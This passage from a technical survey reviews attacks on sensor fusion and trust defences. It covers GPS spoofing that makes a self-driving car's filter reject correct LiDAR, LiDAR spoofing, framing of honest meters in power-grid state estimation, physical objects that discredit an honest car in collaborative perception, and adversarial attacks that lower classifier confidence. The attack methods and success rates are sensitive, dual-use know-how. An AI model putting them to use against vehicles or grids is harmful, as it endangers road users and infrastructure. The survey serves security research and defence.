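3. The attacker places the next false position further out. It still passes the gate, because the gate measures distance from an estimate that has already shifted.
4. The correct LiDAR position ends up so far from the estimate that the gate rejects it. The GPS is now the only source correcting the position.

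Shen and colleagues confirmed the last step in the filter's logs, where the LiDAR positions failed the outlier test in the later part of these windows. The error also grew in much the same way when they removed the LiDAR from the noise-free data.

The car then leaves its lane because the controller responds correctly to a wrong position estimate. If the filter places the car too far to the right, the controller steers left to re-centre it, and the real car moves left by about the size of the error.

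Because a high LiDAR uncertainty also widens the gate, the filter may reject the LiDAR only after that uncertainty returns to normal. Suppose the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the LiDAR's stated standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.3 metres. A gate with the usual 5% threshold then accepts LiDAR positions up to 0.62 metres from the estimate, instead of 0.28 metres. If the estimate drifts 0.4 metres from the true position, the gate still accepts the LiDAR. Once the LiDAR's stated standard deviation returns to 0.1 metres, the gate rejects it, although its position is correct.

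### What makes a take-over possible

Shen and colleagues derived four factors that might contribute to a take-over and compared them across the windows of the real recording. The odds ratio in the table estimates how many times higher the odds of a take-over were when the factor was high.

| Factor | Correlation with take-over | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's uncertainty at the start | 0.42 | 21.1 |
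| LiDAR's stated uncertainty | 0.44 | 11.8 |
| Gap between LiDAR position and unattacked estimate | 0.12 | 5.9 |
| Inertial readings | 0.01 | 2.0 |

The filter's uncertainty and the LiDAR's reported uncertainty matter most, though the correlations are moderate and all the windows come from one four-minute drive. In the synthetic data, raising either one increased the error that spoofing could cause.

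The LiDAR uncertainty test comes close to directly testing how suppression affects a fused position, because the LiDAR positions stayed correct and only their stated uncertainty changed. But the researchers edited the uncertainty in the data, so the test does not show that an attacker could raise it from outside the car.

### Waiting for a weak moment

An attacker on the road cannot see the filter's uncertainty, and Shen and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to control. In their attack, FusionRipper, the attacker follows the car, spoofs its GPS with a constant sideways offset, and watches for a moment when the filter is vulnerable. If the car strays about 0.3 metres from the centre of its lane, the filter is probably giving the GPS more weight than usual, and the attacker starts to increase the offset exponentially.

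Shen and colleagues tested FusionRipper on six recorded drives, one from Baidu and five from KAIST, a Korean university. When the attack could last two minutes, it shifted the position estimate far enough to take the vehicle off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every drive, and far enough to take it into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took less than 30 seconds on average.

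The attack needed both stages to succeed reliably. On the Baidu drive, the constant offset alone achieved the off-road goal in 14.1% of attempts and the growing offset alone in 10.1%, compared with 98% for the two together. Random offsets of up to 10 metres succeeded in 3.7% of attempts.

These rates come from the best attack settings for each drive, which a real attacker would not know in advance. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings on four KAIST drives and applied them to the remaining one, the average success rates were 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the oncoming lane.

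The researchers inserted the false positions into the data without transmitting any signals. In *Demo*, Shen, Won and colleagues ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator. The car hit a concrete barrier in one scenario and drove over the kerb into a stop sign in another.

The KAIST results also show that an attack can succeed without any rise in the LiDAR's stated uncertainty. Those recordings lack the map that Baidu's locator requires, so Shen and colleagues gave the filter perfectly correct LiDAR positions with a constant stated uncertainty, and FusionRipper still succeeded. In the synthetic test, which also had a perfect LiDAR, the error stayed below 8 centimetres, so the difference must come from noise in the other data or from the longer attack. Raising the LiDAR's uncertainty might have shortened the wait on the KAIST drives, but it could have added little to the success rate.

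### Choosing the moment by the car's motion

Shen and colleagues found no significant link between the inertial readings and take-overs. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues disputed this in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025). When they spoofed the GPS of cars that were turning and accelerating at once, the GPS took over in 16.7% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues built their own filter and fed it synthetic drives to study the effect without sensor noise. The GPS gain rose as the car accelerated harder on a straight road. At an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, a constant false offset moved the estimate about 16% further than expected. But when they removed the velocity measurement from the filter, the excess was about 17% at every acceleration, so the influence of acceleration depends on how the filter is built.

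A higher GPS gain also does not mean that the LiDAR has lost weight relative to the GPS. If the filter is less sure of its prediction, it moves further towards every position measurement. When it processes a LiDAR and a GPS position together, with variances R_L and R_G, the ratio of the GPS weight to the LiDAR weight is

R_L / R_G

This ratio does not include the prediction's uncertainty. The prediction from the inertial data, which is also honest, is the source that loses weight.

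Zhang and colleagues' attack starts when the car accelerates or cruises at high speed, and it increases the offset without a separate search stage. They compared it with FusionRipper on one Baidu dataset, with the random errors in the spoofing tripled.

| | FusionRipper | Chosen by motion |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road success | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| Wrong-way success | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Average time, off-road | 20.2 s | 16.6 s |
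| Average time, wrong-way | 24.5 s | 21.8 s |

The timing was also more predictable. The standard deviation of the off-road attack time was 3.6 seconds, compared with 12.3 for FusionRipper.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing when to attack. The two attacks used different starting offsets and growth rates, and the 82% combines results for accelerating and cruising. Shen and colleagues had also measured an off-road success rate of 84.3% for FusionRipper with tripled errors on their Baidu drive, far above the 59.5% in the later comparison. The error models were not identical, but compared with 84.3%, there would be no improvement in the off-road success rate.

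Zhang and colleagues also inserted false GPS positions into the data of a real vehicle running Apollo at 1 to 4 metres per second, and the vehicle struck the kerb. As in the FusionRipper tests, they left the LiDAR untouched. They point out that an attacker could also make the filter briefly more vulnerable, for instance by forcing the car to stop and accelerate again. That would increase the filter's reliance on position measurements without disturbing any sensor directly.

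### Could an attacker make the LiDAR less certain?

An attacker who could raise the LiDAR's reported uncertainty on demand would not have to wait for it to rise on its own. Recent attacks have disrupted LiDAR positioning by interfering with the laser returns, but they mostly make the LiDAR position wrong. Their results measure position error, not the uncertainty that a filter would use to weight the LiDAR.

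Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, looked for places where such interference would do the most damage. A locator finds the car's position by shifting the scan until it fits the map, and each laser point constrains that position more in some directions than in others. A flat wall beside the road, for example, fixes the car's sideways position but barely constrains its position along the road. Nagata and colleagues added up these constraints in a matrix H and found the direction in which they were weakest. They then looked for places where the points that constrain the position most in that direction lie within the roughly 80 degrees that one device can alter.

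In road tests, the attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in three common LiDAR algorithms. The threat model excludes fusion with GPS or inertial data, so no other source could gain weight.

Interference might also raise the LiDAR's uncertainty, which in least-squares fitting is often estimated as proportional to the inverse of the matrix H. If N equally useful points with independent errors fix the position in one direction, the standard deviation is proportional to 1/√N. Removing an 80-degree sector from an evenly spaced ring of such points removes 22% of them and raises the standard deviation by only 13%. If the sector holds 90% of the useful points, removing it more than triples the standard deviation.

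The places identified by Nagata and colleagues' score would therefore be promising for suppression too, if the locator computes its uncertainty this way. Suppression would also require the position to stay correct, and an error of 4.2 metres is far outside ordinary LiDAR noise.

*WIP* (Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attack that gradually shifted false copies of walls or poles while the car stood at a traffic light. The LiDAR position followed the false structures. The average maximum error ranged from 8.7 to 23.9 metres in four scenes with LiDAR alone, and from 7.0 to 12.3 metres with a filter that also used accurate inertial and speed data. The filter test did not include GPS.

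The simulated car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system that rejects a LiDAR position if the score for how well the scan matches the map falls below a threshold. As the false structures moved, the score fell, and without the other data the position error grew until the score crossed the threshold. The LiDAR then lost all its weight, but its position was already wrong by more than 8 metres. Tanaka and colleagues do not report whether a stated uncertainty rose as the score fell.

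Tanaka and colleagues also tested hiding real structures from the LiDAR. Adding a building to a scene with two poles made the attack difficult, because laser returns from the building supported the correct position. When a truck parked between the car and the building blocked those returns, the average maximum error was 8.758 metres, almost the same as the 8.661 metres in the scene without the building. They say that occlusion amplifies the attack, but this one test shows only that it restored the attack's original effect.

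Occlusion alone might come closer to strict suppression, since it removes evidence for the correct position without adding evidence for a false one. Researchers could test this by blocking part of the LiDAR's view without injecting anything, then recording its position estimate, its reported uncertainty and the weight the filter gives it. If the uncertainty rises but the position estimate doesn't shift, spoofing the GPS at the same time would show whether the less certain LiDAR still limits the resulting position error.

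SLAMSpoof works best where the surroundings have few distinct features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to places with many distinct features by injecting false surfaces that all push the estimated position in the same direction and moving them back and forth. In simulations with three algorithms, 87.2% of these attacks caused an error of at least 3 metres, compared with 22.8% of attacks using a stationary false wall. In indoor experiments with real equipment, the share was nearly 100%.

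Some of these algorithms combine LiDAR with inertial data, but none of the tests included GPS, and success again meant a large position error. False surfaces may also lower the reported uncertainty, whereas suppression needs to raise it. They add constraints to H, so a locator that derives its uncertainty from H could report a wrong position with lower uncertainty.

A fusion system may discount a LiDAR under this kind of attack because its position estimate disagrees with other data. Nagata and colleagues propose a defence that discards the LiDAR position when it conflicts with the inertial estimate and relies on inertial data until the attack ends. In a car that also uses GPS, a similar rule would remove the main check on a spoofed GPS position while the LiDAR attack lasted.

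## Can an honest source be discredited without tampering with its data?

*Framing* means making an honest source look faulty by creating disagreement between it and other sources, without altering its data channel. An attacker can do this by falsifying other sources or by arranging a scene that honest sources perceive differently. Many systems compare each source with the others and discard the one that fits worst, which may be the honest one.

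One example is the take-over effect in vehicle positioning, where false GPS data moves the filter's estimate and the filter then rejects correct LiDAR positions. Researchers have studied framing more directly in power grids and in groups of cars that share what they detect.

### How a residual test removes the wrong meter

The control centre of a power grid collects readings from meters on the lines and at the buses, the points where lines meet, and uses them to estimate the voltage and phase angle at every bus. *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2013) studies an attacker who can falsify some of these readings.

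In a simplified linear form, the readings are

z = Hx + e

where x contains the unknown phase angles, H describes how each reading depends on them, and e is noise. The control centre picks the estimate that best fits the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. The *residual* of a meter is the difference between its actual reading and the reading that the estimate predicts. The control centre then checks for bad data in a loop:

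1. It squares each residual, divides it by the meter's noise variance and adds up the results. If the total is below a threshold, it accepts the estimate.
2. If not, it divides each residual by the standard deviation that the residual would have with good data, and removes the meter with the largest result, ignoring the sign.
3. It computes a new estimate from the remaining meters and returns to step 1.

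This loop handles a single broken meter well. Suppose three meters, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, measure a quantity whose true value is 0. If one meter reads 1 and the others read 0, the average is 1/3 and the residuals are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. The loop removes the broken meter, and the estimate returns to 0.

Suppose an attacker shifts two of the meters by 1, so the readings are 1, 1 and 0. The average is 2/3 and the residuals are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. The total in step 1 is 67, above the threshold of 6.4 that gives a false alarm rate of 4%. The loop removes the honest meter because it has the largest residual. The other two agree, so the final estimate is 1 and no alarm remains. Without the check, the error would have been 2/3 instead of 1.

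An attacker trying to avoid the alarm could shift the two meters by only about 0.31, which would move the average by 0.21. A framing attacker triggers the alarm on purpose and can then cause an error of any size.

If the attacker shifts two meters out of four, the readings are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 1/2 and every residual has size 1/2, so noise or an arbitrary choice decides which meter the loop removes first. The other meter with the same reading is then outnumbered two to one, so the loop removes it too. The final estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

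A better test could not break this tie from the readings alone. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) states that if an attacker may control up to s sensors in a linear system, the true state is uniquely recoverable only if the system would still be observable after losing any 2s sensors. With two of the four meters attacked, that would mean losing all four. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) uses the same argument to show that recovery fails when an attacker controls half of the sensors.

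### Half of a critical set is enough

In a real grid, the meters measure different quantities, so an attacker does not need a majority of all of them. The relevant group is a *critical set*. If the control centre loses every meter in the set, it can no longer determine the state of the grid, but it still can if it keeps at least one of them. In the example with three equal meters, the critical set is all three.

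An attacker who controls a whole critical set can make all the readings fit a false state, leaving no suspicious residuals. Kim and colleagues show that framing can achieve the same result with about half of the set. The attacker falsifies one part of the set and frames the rest. Among the false readings that would fit a false state once the framed meters are removed, the attacker chooses those that produce the largest normalized residuals at the framed meters, then scales them to set the size of the error. The attacker must know H but not the current readings.

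The attack may succeed even if the loop removes some of the falsified meters and keeps some of the framed ones, as long as some false data remains at the end.

The *factor-of-two theorem* states when this works. Let Δx be a change in the grid's state that only the meters in the critical set would register. Divide the set into two parts, S₁ and S₂. Then run the loop without noise on an attack of strength 1 through S₁, and suppose that the estimate always ends up wrong by the same amount y, however the loop resolves any ties. As the noise approaches zero, the following results become certain:

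- An attack of strength η through S₁ leaves readings that fit a state wrong by ηy.
- An attack of strength η through S₂ leaves readings that fit a state wrong by η(Δx − y).

Because y and Δx − y cannot both be zero, at least one of the two parts lets the attacker cause an arbitrarily large error, but the theorem does not guarantee that both do. In the three-meter example, Δx is 1. Falsifying the pair gives y = 1, so falsifying the single meter gives an error of 1 − 1 = 0. The theorem does not apply to two meters against two, because the result depends on how the loop resolves the tie.

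Kim and colleagues consider the low-noise assumption reasonable because the noise in most practical meters is below about 0.5% of the signal. To see how often the other condition holds, they searched two standard test networks, with 14 and 118 buses, for cuts, which are sets of lines whose removal splits the network in two. The meters on those lines and at their ends form a critical set if each piece is connected.

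A random search found 118 cuts in the 14-bus network and 290 in the 118-bus network. For every cut, splitting the critical set nearly in half met the theorem's condition. The critical sets averaged 15.7 meters in the smaller network and 12.7 in the larger one, so an attacker would need about eight and six meters, respectively, instead of the full set.

Kim and colleagues then simulated the attack with the full nonlinear equations. In the 14-bus network, they falsified three meters and framed four honest ones. The total change was 1% to 3% of the total size of all readings. As they reduced the meter noise, the estimation error fell towards zero both without an attack and under an attack designed to avoid the alarm, but under the framing attack it levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the size of the attack. The framing attack succeeded even though the framed meters outnumbered the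 falsified ones, so a simple count of meters does not decide the outcome in a network. It also succeeded in the 118-bus network with the same numbers of falsified and framed meters.

An attacker who controls more meters can also choose where the error appears. With six falsified meters in the 14-bus network, framing one group of four meters made the phase angle at bus 3 wrong by 2.2 degrees, and framing another group made the angle at bus 12 wrong by 2.9 degrees.

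The attacker does not even have to know H. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) replaced it with patterns learned from 1,000 past sets of readings. In one test on the 14-bus network, the attacker falsified seven meters and framed seven others, but could read only 13 meters and none of the framed ones. The attack worked about as well as one based on full knowledge of the grid.

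Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath (2015), in *Data Attacks on Power Grids*, assumed a different removal rule. Their control centre removes the smallest number of meters that makes the remaining readings consistent. An attacker then has to falsify more than half of the meters in a cut, and the control centre removes the honest minority. If a cut contains k meters, the attacker needs

⌊1 + k/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. This attack can succeed where an undetectable one is impossible. One tamper-proof meter in every cut rules out undetectable attacks, but framing still works on any cut in which fewer than half of the meters are tamper-proof. Deka and colleagues conclude that preventing it requires making at least half of all the meters tamper-proof. *Optimal Data Attacks on Power Grids* (2015) extends the analysis to an attacker who can also jam meters.

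### Disagreement instead of uncertainty

Suppression makes the honest source look imprecise by raising its stated uncertainty. Framing leaves the source's measurement and stated uncertainty unchanged. It moves the estimate that a disagreement gate compares the source with, so the source looks precise but wrong.

High accuracy therefore does not protect a source from framing. Suppose the honest meter in the three-meter example is ten times as accurate as the others, with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Inverse-variance weighting gives it 98% of the weight, so the two false meters move the estimate by only 0.02. The residuals are 0.98 for each false meter and −0.02 for the honest one. But the loop divides the size of each residual by the standard deviation it would have with good data, which gives 9.9 for each false meter and 14 for the honest one. The loop therefore removes the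 honest meter, and the error rises from 0.02 to 1.

When there are two equal false meters and one honest meter, the honest meter's normalized residual is always at least 1.4 times as large as theirs, however accurate it is. This happens because an accurate meter pulls the estimate very close to its own reading, so even a small remaining gap between the two is very unlikely with good data.

The estimate would be nearly the same if the attacker instead suppressed the honest meter by raising its stated standard deviation to 1. The meter's weight would fall to 0.5%, and the estimate would be wrong by 0.995. The total in step 1 would be only about 1, so the alarm would not go off. In both cases the error comes from the two false meters.

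In the take-over effect, a single false source can make the filter discount an honest one. Earlier false positions have already moved the filter's running estimate, so the estimate acts as a second false source.

### Honest cars that contradict each other

The grid attacks require the attacker to falsify some data. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrustFlip, a framing attack that uses no false data. The attack targets *collaborative perception*, in which cars share what their sensors detect to cover each other's blind spots.

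A hacked car could send false detections to the group, so some defences give less weight to a car that contradicts the others. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) presents one such defence. It defines a car's trust as the degree to which its information is consistent with trusted cars and physical laws. MATE calculates the area visible to each car's LiDAR, and a car loses trust if it does not report an object that the group has detected in that area. MATE then weights each car's data by its trust during fusion.

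The TrustFlip attacker places an object on the road that one chosen car, the victim, fails to detect while other cars detect it. Liu and colleagues designed three such objects:

- a car with a modified rear surface
- a normal car with a small panel mounted behind it
- a hollow structure of two parallel boards, about the size of a car

Laser pulses from directly behind pass between the boards of the hollow structure and hit the ground, while pulses from the side hit a board. In simulation, the victim's detector missed the car with the modified rear in 91% of frames, compared with 9% for an ordinary car. Other cars detected the modified car in 61% of frames.

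The victim misses this one obstacle and reports empty space in its place. Its data channel is intact and its other detections are unaffected, but the defence discounts those detections too.

Liu and colleagues tested four defences. MATE compares tracked objects over ten frames, and CAD compares maps of free and occupied space. LUCIA and MADE compare the internal features that the cars' neural networks produce. The researchers used OPV2V, a simulated dataset with 430 scenarios of two to five cars, and V2X-Real, which contains real recordings from five vehicles and roadside units.

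The table gives the percentage of cases in which the defence penalized the victim, for the detector and object with the highest rate. A case is a ten-frame scenario for MATE and a single frame for the others. For CAD, the table gives the percentage of frames in which it reported a conflict at the object's position.

| Dataset | Defence | Ordinary car | Adversarial object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | MATE | 12.93 | 87.76 |
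| OPV2V | LUCIA | 36.56 | 57.48 |
| OPV2V | MADE | 9.89 | 52.14 |
| OPV2V | CAD | – | 50.84 |
| V2X-Real | MATE | 27.78 | 55.16 |
| V2X-Real | MADE | 9.28 | 44.38 |
| V2X-Real | LUCIA | 29.62 | 40.33 |

The highest rate, 87.76%, is for MATE on simulated data. The real recordings are noisier, which interrupts the evidence against the victim and also makes MATE penalize honest vehicles more often when there is no attack.

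### How much the group loses

The effect on detection was smaller than the effect on trust. Liu and colleagues measured average precision, a detection score that falls with both missed and false objects. In the 87.76% case, it fell from 87.1% to 83.0%. When they deleted only the victim's detection of the target object, MATE penalized the victim in 98.3% of scenarios, but average precision was still 84.5%. A group can lose one car's data without losing much accuracy if other cars cover the same area.

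The largest loss was 6.0 percentage points, from 80.8% to 74.8%, in a test of LUCIA. But in that test LUCIA penalized the victim in 32.9% of frames, barely more than the 31.7% with an ordinary car. The object may have directly made detection harder. LUCIA may also have shifted weight between the cars without taking the victim's share below 10%, the threshold for a successful attack.

Excluding the victim from every frame, with no adversarial object present, lowered average precision by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector. An attacker can do more damage by waiting for a scene in which the victim detects something that the other cars cannot. In sets of 50 scenarios selected to favour the attacker, the penalty rate reached 91% and average precision fell by up to 13 points.

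The attack is also demanding, because the attacker needs full knowledge of the detector, the defence and its thresholds to design the object. On the road, the attacker has to keep the object in front of the victim, and the victim within a cone of about 5 degrees behind the object, while another car sees the object from a clearly different angle. Random errors of up to 10 degrees in the object's heading lowered the success rate against MATE only slightly for the car with the modified rear, from 87.8% to 85.7%, but the rate for the hollow structure fell from 66.7% to 46.9%.

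Liu and colleagues also built full-size versions of the hollow structure and the rear panel, from the initial rather than the optimized designs. With all vehicles stationary, a detector missed both objects from behind but detected them from the side. This confirms that real objects can cause the disagreement, but the test did not include a defence that could attribute the disagreement to a car.

The sources in these experiments are separate vehicles, not sensors on one car. A camera and a LiDAR on the same roof view an object from nearly the same angle, so the hollow structure would not make their readings disagree in the same way. To make one of them look unreliable, an attacker would need something that different kinds of sensor register differently, or would have to falsify the other sensors' readings, as in the laser attack that makes a camera and a LiDAR both detect the same phantom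 object.

### The sensitivity-attribution dilemma

A defence that reacts to a disagreement about a single object can catch a hacked car that sends false data about one pedestrian, but it can also penalize an honest car that misses one strange object. Liu and colleagues call this the *sensitivity-attribution dilemma*. Defences that smooth over small disagreements withstand TrustFlip better, but the smoothing also leaves them with less evidence when a car does send false data.

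LUCIA shows this trade-off within a single defence. It can average the cars' features over larger areas before comparing them. The larger the areas, the less often TrustFlip succeeded, because averaging diluted the disagreement, but averaging would also dilute a hacked car's false object.

Liu and colleagues separately tested a fifth defence, ROBOSAC, which compares complete lists of detected objects. TrustFlip rarely worked against it, because one disputed object barely changes the similarity between two lists. For the same reason, ROBOSAC often misses false reports about a few objects. In later tests by the same team, reported in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it rejected a hacked car that hid or invented between one and three objects in only 1.6% to 5.7% of cases, about as often as it rejected honest cars.

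In the same tests, when a car hid one object, MATE flagged the car in 77% to 97% of cases, depending on the attack. But it also flagged 22% to 28% of honest cars before any attack began. TrustFlip exploited MATE more successfully than it did any other defence.

The later paper proposes a defence called SABER, which can keep a separate trust score for each car's reports about each object. The lowest of these scores limits the car's overall trust, so a hacked car cannot offset one false report with many correct ones. An honest car that keeps missing a TrustFlip object could not offset those misses either. SABER may therefore be more exposed to framing than MATE. This is an inference from its design, because the main experiments involved only cars that sent false data.

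SABER also cannot resolve every conflict. If only one honest car can see the disputed object, SABER may be unable to tell whether that car's report or the attacker's is correct. This is the same problem as the tie between equal groups of meters.

### Masking the disputed region

Liu and colleagues propose TrustReflect, a countermeasure to TrustFlip. Each car runs the group's defence on its own data. If the result looks suspicious in some region, the car marks that region as uncertain in its next messages, and the other cars ignore that region when they calculate trust. The car's data about everything else still counts. In the experiments, a car began marking a region after two consecutive frames of disagreement.

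TrustReflect reduced TrustFlip's success rate by between 35% and 100% in relative terms. The table gives the penalty rates with TrustReflect, in percent, for the same OPV2V tests as above.

| Defence | Ordinary car | Adversarial object |
|---|---|---|
| MATE | 9.5 | 28.6 |
| LUCIA | 10.9 | 10.3 |
| MADE | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| CAD | – | 0.5 |

With MATE, the victim still lost its trust three times as often as it did with an ordinary car. With LUCIA, TrustReflect also lowered the penalty rate for an ordinary car from 36.6% to 10.9%, so part of the improvement was unrelated to the attack.

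TrustReflect also helps explain LUCIA's 6.0-point loss. Masking the disputed regions raised average precision by 5.9 points in that test, compared with 2.1 points when the object was an ordinary car. The mask changes only how LUCIA calculates trust, so much of the loss probably came from weight shifts that the 10% criterion missed.

A hacked car could misuse the mask to avoid a penalty by marking a region as uncertain. Any false object it reported there would have no effect, because the other cars exclude its data for that region from fusion. But it could leave a real obstacle there unreported without losing trust, a case that Liu and colleagues leave outside their threat model.

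## Is suppression cheaper than corrupting a stream directly?

Suppressing a stream is sometimes easier than corrupting it directly. Lowering a classifier's confidence to about one half usually doesn't take a larger disturbance than changing its label. But a suppressed stream only stops supporting the correct answer, so the attacker also needs another stream that supports a wrong one. If the attacker has to falsify that stream too, corrupting the honest stream directly is probably easier.

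The effort an attack requires depends on the size of the disturbance, the queries or knowledge needed to find it, and the number of streams the attacker has to reach.

### Size of the disturbance

Galil and El-Yaniv argue that attacks on confidence need smaller disturbances than most label-changing attacks, because they only have to move an image towards the boundary between two classes, not across it. A short proof supports this for softmax confidence.

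Suppose a disturbance δ changes the label of an image x from m to something else. Apply only a fraction t of the disturbance, and let

g(t) = pₘ(x + tδ) − r(x + tδ)

where pₘ is the probability of class m and r is the highest probability among the other classes. At t = 0 this gap is positive, and at t = 1 it is negative. If the model's output changes continuously, the gap must be zero somewhere in between. At that point two classes tie for first place, and two equal probabilities cannot both exceed one half. Just before the first tie, the label is still m and the confidence is about one half or lower. The scaled-down disturbance is never larger than the original.

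The proof also shows how an attacker can find a tie. The attacker starts with a disturbance that changes the label, tries half of it, then tries a quarter or three quarters depending on the resulting label, and so on. Ten steps locate a tie to within a thousandth of the original disturbance, and each step requires only the model's label.

The argument assumes that the output changes continuously and that the attacker can apply a fraction of the disturbance. Ordinary image networks satisfy the first assumption, but many LiDAR networks do not, because they begin by sorting points into cells, and a slight shift can move a point into another cell and make the output jump. Rounding to whole brightness levels mildly violates the second, since the attacker can still change fewer pixels.

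The second premise fails more seriously for graph networks, because the attacker can only add or remove whole connections. When Dang and colleagues used the older gap objective, many attacks failed without making any usable change. Most of these failures were on predictions with about 0.55 confidence, so close to the boundary that adding or removing one connection could change the label.

The proof covers only softmax confidence. Suppose an evidential network with three classes assigns 40 units of evidence to "pedestrian" and none to the others, and each brightness level of disturbance can shift the evidence for every class by up to 10 units. Two levels are enough for a tie, with 20 units each for "pedestrian" and "cyclist". But the total evidence is still 40 units, so the uncertainty stays at 0.07. To raise the uncertainty to 0.5, the attacker has to cut the total to 3 units, which takes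 3.7 levels. In this example, suppression needs almost twice as much disturbance as changing the label.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) and epistemic uncertainty scores can also stay normal when two labels are tied. Raising these scores might therefore take a smaller or a larger disturbance than changing the label, depending on the network.

### Queries

Obadinma counted the queries that an attacker needs when a model reveals its class probabilities but not its parameters. The tests used two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the attention-based ViT. The images came from CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, which contain pictures of everyday objects, and from a dataset of German traffic signs.

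The attack builds on *Square Attack* (2019), which repeatedly changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if it brings the attacker closer to the goal. In Obadinma's version, the goal is to lower or raise confidence, and the attack rejects any change that alters the label. Each pixel could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels, and each attack stopped after 1,000 iterations.

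One experiment compared the number of queries needed to raise confidence by 10 percentage points with the number needed to lower it by 10. The test images started with a confidence within one point of 80% or 90%. The table gives the average query counts.

| Model and dataset | 90%, lowered | 90%, raised | 80%, lowered | 80%, raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 8.5 | 36.5 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
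| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 39.4 | 225.6 | 17.5 | 30.0 |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 11.7 | 98.5 | 9.2 | 18.6 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 20.0 | 883.7 | 8.8 | 55.8 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 264.7 | 700.7 | 149.5 | 323.9 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 31.0 | 235.3 | 16.1 | 140.1 |

Lowering confidence took fewer queries in every case. However, equal changes in percentage points are not equally difficult, because a softmax output can approach 100% but never reach it. For ViT on CIFAR-100, the attacks that started at 90% raised the average confidence only to 97.1%, so many of them probably missed their target.

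Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a fairer scale. Going from 90% to 80% lowers them by 0.81, while going from 90% to 99% raises them by 2.40, about three times as much. From 80%, a 10-point fall lowers them by 0.54 and a 10-point rise raises them by 0.81, a ratio of 1.5. The queries for ResNet on CIFAR-100 at 80% match this ratio, but the gaps for ViT on the same dataset are much larger than log-odds explain.

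The experiment also compares lowering confidence in a label with raising confidence in the same label, and does not test changing the label. The comparison is relevant when the camera is right and the radar is wrong, because an attacker could then either lower the camera's confidence or raise the radar's confidence in its wrong label. If radar classifiers behave like these image classifiers, lowering the camera's confidence would take fewer queries.

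An appendix compares Obadinma's strongest attack, which lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, with the ordinary label-changing attack, but only on accuracy and calibration error, not on the number of queries. The original paper on the method gives rough figures for changing labels under the same limit of 0.05. Changing a ResNet-50's label on ImageNet photographs took 73 queries on average, with a median of 11, when the attack started from a pattern of stripes. Obadinma left out the stripes because they tend to change labels. With a random starting pattern, the average was 91 and the median 26.

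A full underconfidence attack on ResNet-50, which aims for a near tie, took an average of 74 queries (median 43) on CIFAR-100 and 198 (median 103) on traffic signs. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it doesn't suggest that full suppression saves queries. This is plausible because a near tie is right next to the decision boundary. An attacker saves queries by stopping earlier, as in the 10-point drop that took only 8.5 queries.

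Two later studies found lowering confidence harder, though neither counted queries. Dang and colleagues easily raised a graph network's confidence in its predicted class to nearly 1 but had more trouble lowering it. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) found that an ordinary label-changing attack created a larger mismatch between confidence and accuracy than an attack that lowers confidence in correct labels. That paper is an unfinished draft with empty results tables. The overconfidence it describes is in wrong labels, so its finding does not contradict Obadinma's result.

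In one of the draft's examples, a network recognized a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 40.1% confidence. When each pixel could change by at most 0.03, one disturbance produced a wrong label with 76% confidence, and another kept the correct label but reduced the confidence to 2.3%.

### Knowledge of the model

Full knowledge of a model does not guarantee a better underconfidence attack. Obadinma's gradient-based version lowered ResNet's average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.916 to 0.747, while the random search lowered it to 0.465 under the same limit on disturbance size. The gradient-based version discarded most of each update to preserve the label. Scaling back a disturbance that had already changed the label would probably have worked better.

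An attacker can also prepare the disturbance on a different model from the target. Images altered to lower ViT's confidence also lowered ResNet's average confidence, from 0.916 to 0.780 with the random search and to 0.729 with the gradient-based attack. The attacker did not need to query ResNet, but Obadinma did not report whether ResNet's labels changed. Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attack also relies on other networks, and it needs at most about 16 queries per image to check the target's label.

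An attacker can add noise without querying the model or knowing how it works. *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026) describes a system that combines a sound waveform with a spectrogram, which shows how the sound's frequencies change over time. On clean recordings, each stream had a weight near 0.5. When the researchers added noise to either stream, weight shifted to the other.

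That model had been trained on similar noise, and the experiment did not test whether the noisy stream would still have given the correct label. It therefore demonstrates suppression only in the loose form. On a car, an attacker might get a similar effect with motion blur. Zhou and colleagues simulated blur that imitates an earlier attack, which used sound to disturb a camera's stabilizer. But noise and blur do not always lower a stream's weight, and the attacker has little control over whether the stream still gives the correct label.

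### Removing evidence and reversing it

A cheap attack is useful only if it changes the fused decision. Suppose a fusion rule adds up weighted log-odds. Each stream i contributes

wᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

where pᵢ is its probability for "pedestrian", and the system decides "pedestrian" if the sum is positive. Let the honest camera contribute L, and let the other streams contribute R in total.

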